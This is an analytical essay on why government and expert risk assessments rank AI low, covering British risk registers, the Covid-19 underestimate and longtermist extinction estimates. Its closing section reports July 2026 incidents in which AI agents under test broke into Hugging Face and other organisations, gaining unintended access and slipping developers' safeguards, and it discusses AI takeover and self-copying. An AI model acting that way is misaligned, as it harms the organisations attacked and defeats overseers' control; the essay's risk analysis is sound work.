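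Companies increasingly record AI both as a separate entry and within other entries. Help Net Security's *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire* reports that 54% of the 225 senior risk and assurance leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner in 2025 said their organisations do both. The share that list AI only as a separate entry fell from 36% in 2024 to 23% in 2025. Recording AI both ways lets companies see what it adds to each existing risk and still record problems that fit no other entry.

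Splitting AI into several entries can also make it look more important, if the entries have AI in their names. Help Net Security reported that four of the top five risks in a recent Gartner ranking were about AI: its use in finding software flaws, mistaken AI strategies, competitors who use it better, and workers who aren't ready for it. A single entry for AI would have taken one place at most. The British register also splits AI's harms, but it names the entries after the target or weapon, which makes AI look less important.

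The British arrangement obscures loss of control more than any other AI risk. Adding up AI's share of every cyber, biological and military entry would still leave out loss of control, because those entries describe people attacking something. The digital failure and infrastructure entries come closer, but they describe systems that stop working rather than systems that keep working towards the wrong goal. Officials cover loss of control in the separate AI risk register that Jarvis described, but they haven't published any scores.

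Planning for common consequences is also least useful for existential catastrophe, the outcome that matters most to Ord. After a flood or a cyber attack, people outside the affected area can send help, and those affected can rely on stockpiles until services return. By definition, nobody could recover from an existential catastrophe, so almost all useful work has to come beforehand. That work depends on the cause, because a measure that stops a virus from leaving a laboratory does nothing to stop an AI system from copying itself to another country.

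## Who makes the judgments and what evidence they accept

Scales and categories account for much of AI's low place on official lists, but people also disagree when they answer the same question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged. They had the same definition and deadline, so the eightfold difference must come from their beliefs and the evidence they were willing to trust.

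### The people behind the assessments

The staff who own a risk in the British register usually know that hazard better than anyone else in government, but they have incentives both to understate risks and to overstate them. A department that reports a grave risk has to plan for it, and may struggle to get the money. A House of Lords committee complained in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the Treasury and other departments discouraged long-term spending on prevention. Yet no official wants to explain why a disaster was missing from the register. David Blagden, who studies international security, told the committee that officials add risks or broaden categories because "we do not want to be proven wrong".

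AI is a particularly awkward risk to assign to one department. The science department, which keeps the separate AI risk register, also promotes the use of AI in the British economy, so its staff may hesitate to publish an alarming score. An AI emergency could also involve hospitals, banks and the power grid, which are the responsibility of other departments. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* includes a 2022 government finding that planning can stall for new kinds of crisis that don't clearly fall to one department, and that departments are sometimes "reluctant to take responsibility".

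The business and policy leaders who answer the Forum's and the United Nations' surveys consider a wider range of risks but know less about most of them. They lose nothing by giving a careless rating, and news coverage probably affects their answers, as it seems to have done for infectious disease. Many also decide whether their own organisations adopt AI. They can see its effects on jobs and costs first-hand, but their work gives them little reason to think about an AI takeover.

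The scientists who set the Doomsday Clock are better placed to judge technical evidence. They also have reputations to protect and must agree on a text, so it is harder for them to publish a claim that some of them consider speculative. The Bulletin's need to attract attention encourages such claims, though it can also attract attention by warning only about nuclear weapons.

Unlike a committee, Ord was able to spend years on the question and publish a figure that no department or board would have agreed on. But people rarely make a career of studying human extinction unless they already consider it a serious possibility, and the donors who pay for much of the research share their concern. The field's average estimate is therefore probably higher than that of equally well-informed outsiders.

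This selection doesn't make the estimates wrong. Volcanologists are also unusually interested in their subject, but other scientists can check their dates for past eruptions against the rock. Nobody can check Ord's 1 in 10 estimate in that way, so who produced it matters more.

### How officials underestimated a coronavirus

Britain's pandemic preparations provide the best evidence that institutions understate extreme risks. In the 2017 register, officials estimated that an emerging infectious disease, a category that included new coronaviruses, might kill up to 100 people. The House of Lords committee noted that Covid-19 had been recorded as the cause of 166,730 deaths in Britain by 18 November 2021.

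Since 2010, officials had treated pandemic flu as one of the gravest risks to the country, and their scenario allowed for 750,000 deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that they had relied too heavily on this one scenario. For other new diseases they used a much smaller scenario, based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Their expert advisers had called an outbreak on that scale likely, but had warned that they couldn't estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. Officials kept the small scenario anyway, and the version in the 2019 assessment assumed 200 deaths.

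In 2016 health officials held an exercise about a large outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and identified problems with quarantine and protective equipment that became familiar in 2020. But the national assessment kept its smaller scenario. A moderate AI scenario, in which agents disrupt a few companies for a week or two, could mislead planners in the same way if they treated it as the worst case.

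The Inquiry also found that officials had planned to cope with pandemic deaths rather than stop the disease spreading. The same criticism applies to planning for the consequences of an AI disaster without considering how to prevent one.

The House of Lords committee concluded that the whole method had a "bias against low likelihood-high impact risks". It noted that likelihood estimates for risks without good statistics can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, which is enough to move a risk one or two steps on the official scale. Plotting a risk as a single point on a grid can hide that uncertainty and give planners false confidence. The committee also criticised the two-year period that officials then used for every risk. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, told it that "if you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer".

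Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gave the committee advice that suits AI even better. They said officials should consider how quickly a risk can go from unlikely to likely, which they called its velocity. A dam ages over decades and engineers can inspect it every year, but a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked a few months earlier.

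Only some of the committee's proposals would have raised AI's rank. It wanted officials to organise the assessment around common consequences, an approach that already makes AI hard to see in the register. But it also wanted a short separate list of very high-consequence risks, and 15-year assessments for chronic risks, unlikely risks and the most significant ones. AI could have qualified for the list and for all three groups of long-term assessments.

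Engineers reached similar conclusions by studying how industries such as nuclear power and chemicals manage danger. The Cabinet Office commissioned their review in 2021. The University of Sheffield (2023) announced the public version, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, on 21 April 2023. The academy noted that likelihood is especially hard to quantify for malicious threats and events that have never occurred. It advised officials to set priorities mainly by impact and preparedness, and proposed a grid of the two. AI could rank high on such a grid without agreement on its probability, and respondents to the United Nations survey already think international institutions are poorly prepared for it.

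Yet the academy, one of the main critics of the old method, also recommended that officials assess chronic risks through a separate process, linked to the one for acute risks. It had found that chronic risks confused local planners and fitted badly into scenarios about a single event. Officials followed this advice and moved AI into the separate process, which gave it no score, so AI does not now appear on the grid.

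In *Future Proof* (2021), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, proposed a chief risk officer with responsibility across departments and regular use of red teams, groups that look for flaws in a plan. The Covid-19 Inquiry later recommended red teams too. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reported that the inquiry wanted their members to come from outside government.

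Ord was a lead author of *Future Proof*, and the Lords committee had links to the same field. Lord Rees, a committee member, helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University. In *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*, Whittlestone and Hobson explained to the committee how they define and classify existential risks. Longtermists therefore can't treat all of the committee's conclusions as independent support. The academy and the Inquiry provide better support because they worked mostly from engineering practice and government records.

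### What the failure proves

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, defended the old approach before the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. She said nobody could plan for everything and her staff didn't have the capacity to write many pandemic scenarios. Officials tried to build abilities they could adapt quickly to whatever happened. The Inquiry accepted that no government can foresee everything, but thought SARS and MERS had given enough warning of a larger outbreak.

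Researchers who study a disaster afterwards are also bound to find an assessment that was too low. To measure the bias properly, they would need to include hazards that officials rated highly but that never happened. The error over Covid-19 is good evidence that officials choose worst cases that are too mild, but only indirect evidence about their view of human extinction, because most people survived the disease and it came from a family of viruses that scientists already knew.

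A higher score might not have been enough either. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's chair concluded in its *Module 2 Report* that all four UK governments knew in early 2020 that up to 80% of the population might catch the virus in the worst case. They still lost the whole of February. According to Civil Service World, Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, told the Inquiry that the government had concentrated too much on how likely the worst case was.

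Witnesses disagreed about why. Civil Service World reported that David Cameron, George Osborne and Sir Oliver Letwin, all former senior ministers, mentioned groupthink, but others did not. Groupthink could equally affect existential risk researchers, who are a much smaller group than the civil service and often read the same books.

### What the government changed

In the UK's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers rejected only two of the committee's recommendations outright. One would have required operators of essential services to publish plans for continuing to operate during a crisis, and the other would have paid volunteers for missed work. Ministers accepted some proposals on the risk assessment and postponed or softened others. They made further changes in response to the Covid-19 Inquiry.

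| Proposal | Government's response |
|---|---|
| Score several scenarios for one risk | Agreed in 2022, where this would reduce uncertainty and the effects would differ |
| Look further ahead | Extended the period to as much as five years, but kept two for malicious risks |
| Assess chronic risks separately | Agreed |
| Compare impact with preparedness | Started work on a pilot in 2025 |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | Postponed the decision in 2022 |
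| Stop giving emergencies that affect the whole country to a single department | Refused, but made the Cabinet Office joint leader |

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had argued that the health department couldn't order the Home Office to build health checks at the border, or make the Treasury support businesses during a lockdown. The UK government (2025) refused in July to move departments' work to the centre, replying that they have the expertise and contacts in their own sectors and that the move would cause confusion. Leaving the work with departments is reasonable for a power cut, where one department already deals with the electricity companies. Whether that would work for AI systems that had escaped human control depends on how much authority the science department would have over the others.

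The government also promised another review of its method, starting in late 2025, partly to make alternative scenarios more prominent. By July 2025 it had set up five groups of outside experts to challenge assessments and planned three more. These changes make it easier for officials to consider an extreme version of a risk, but the assessment of AI will benefit fully only if officials score AI as a risk.

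Ministers said they kept the two-year period for malicious risks because the uncertainty becomes "unacceptably high" beyond it. Ord would presumably agree that the uncertainty is high, but he publishes estimates for a hundred years because he thinks a rough figure is more useful than none. Much of the disagreement between officials and longtermists is about what to do when the evidence is poor.

### Objections to the longtermist estimates

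In a 2020 article in the journal *Futures*, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods researchers use to estimate existential risk. These ranged from surveys of experts to fault trees, which break a disaster down into the failures that would have to occur for it to happen. They found that no method was best overall, and that researchers often repeated figures from poor applications of a method when better ones were available. They called for a more critical attitude to such figures.

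Ord's estimate for AI depends on one person's judgement, which is quick and flexible but hard for others to check. Breaking it into more steps would make the reasoning clearer, but not necessarily make the answer more reliable. If a takeover requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total risk is about 3%. With a 70% chance at each step, it is about 17%. Two careful people could easily differ by 20 percentage points at each step when there are no records to consult.

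Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked in the field, made a different objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built its unusual values into the study of existential risk. These include a belief in transforming humanity through technology and a readiness to give enormous weight to future lives. These values can affect risk estimates as well as ethical judgments. If humanity survives for a million years in comfortable villages without settling other planets, some longtermists would consider most of its potential lost, and others would see nothing wrong. The two groups would give different probabilities of existential catastrophe even if they agreed on what would happen.

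Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are desirable, and to involve a much wider range of people. A government could follow this advice by asking only about deaths, or about the loss of democratic control, without having to decide whether a world of villages would be a catastrophe. On Ord's figures, AI can still produce more expected deaths than a pandemic, even counting only people already alive, so the objection is a reason not to copy his 1 in 10 into a public register rather than a reason to leave AI out.

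*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, questions one of the main reasons for a high estimate: the common fear that an AI system able to improve itself would rapidly become far more intelligent than humans. Thorstad argues that this claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered. He gives several reasons to expect improvement to slow down. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances, the slowest part of a process can hold back the rest, and computing power requires energy and money.

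Ord can partly agree, since he now describes AI's improvement as more gradual than he once feared. Some scenarios he takes seriously, such as a small group seizing power or people slowly losing their economic influence, don't require a sudden jump in intelligence, so Thorstad's argument weakens the case for them less than the case for an abrupt takeover. Still, anyone whose high risk estimate rests mainly on that jump should lower it.

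Supporters of the estimates can also point out that governments already accept judgement in place of records. British officials score terrorist attacks that have never happened. But they have intelligence reports about actual groups, and outside panels review their work. Officials could put an estimate for AI through the same review and publish it with a very wide range. It would also be useful to know if the panel couldn't agree on a range narrower than the whole grid.

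### Acting without a number

Longtermists also reply that declining to give a number still sets a priority. If a planner divides a fixed budget among the hazards on a scored list and leaves AI off because its probability is too uncertain, AI gets nothing from that budget, just as it would if the planner were certain that the risk was zero.

A blank in a risk register may not be neutral, but governments can also fund work on a danger through other budgets. Britain pays for an institute that tests advanced AI and for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, without publishing an estimate of the chance that people lose control of one. Officials can decide that a danger is serious enough to investigate before they can measure it. But without even a rough estimate, it's hard to say whether £27 million for research is generous or far too little.

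The argument also applies to every other hazard someone can imagine. Scoring them all would make a government's register longer and worse, so it needs some minimum standard of evidence. A number based on weak evidence can also do harm. If officials printed 0.5% for an AI catastrophe beside 0.5% for a type of flood, many readers would assume the two figures were equally reliable.

The House of Lords committee recommended a possible compromise, a classification devised by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. It groups hazards by how they need to be managed, using features such as uncertainty and whether the damage is reversible. One of its six classes covers hazards whose likelihood and extent are both highly uncertain, and loss of control over AI would fit easily in that class. The UK government promised only to give the classes "due consideration".

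### The intrusions of July 2026

British officials have long prepared for a failure of the country's whole electricity network, although Britain has never had one. Critics therefore go too far when they claim, as they sometimes do, that officials who compile risk registers take a danger seriously only after it has happened.

Past events seem to determine how likely and how severe officials expect a hazard to be. Before Covid-19, the health department put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year because there had been three in the twentieth century, according to a ministerial briefing that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published. Officials based the small scenario for other diseases on SARS, and they rewrote their pandemic plans after Covid-19. A worldwide computer outage in 2024 led to the new entry for digital failure.

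AI now has its own precedents: the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, and the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards.

These events show that AI systems can act against real organisations without authorisation and that developers' safeguards can fail to contain them, so loss of control in this limited sense is no longer hypothetical. The intrusions also weaken the Bulletin's suggestion that AI becomes dangerous when people choose to give it control of something important, because the agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them.

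But people regained control, and nobody died. The incidents don't show that the systems had lasting power as a goal, or that they could have kept running against a determined effort to stop them. They happened in tests where people had given the agents a task, so they are poor evidence about whether a system would develop a goal of its own. They also don't establish a probability of extinction, just as a laboratory leak that infects three people doesn't establish the probability of a pandemic.

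People can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same incidents. Suppose two readers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and 1%, and both think such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. They should raise their estimates to about 18% and 2%, which still differ by a factor of about nine. Someone who thinks these warnings are about as likely in a safe world, because they give developers a chance to correct mistakes, should hardly change their estimate.

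Most of the assessments came too early to take the intrusions into account.

| Assessment | Latest date of the judgements or publication |
|---|---|
| RAND's assessment for the US government | Published October 2024 |
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis | Published July 2025 |
| World Economic Forum survey | Closed September 2025 |
| Stimson Center's ten risks for 2026 | Written in late 2025 |
| Doomsday Clock | Set in January 2026 |
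| US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment | Published March 2026 |
| United Nations survey | Closed April 2026 |
| UK National Risk Register | Published 14 July 2026 |
| Survey of US national security officials | Closed 15 July 2026 |

The British register came out a week before OpenAI disclosed that its models were involved in the intrusions. Nobody can fault these assessments for missing the intrusions, but they could all have covered the possibility, as some did. British officials could now add an entry for autonomous AI incidents without waiting for a fixed round of assessments. If they base it only on what happened in July, they may repeat their mistake with SARS, when they treated a small, contained outbreak as a guide to the worst that could happen.
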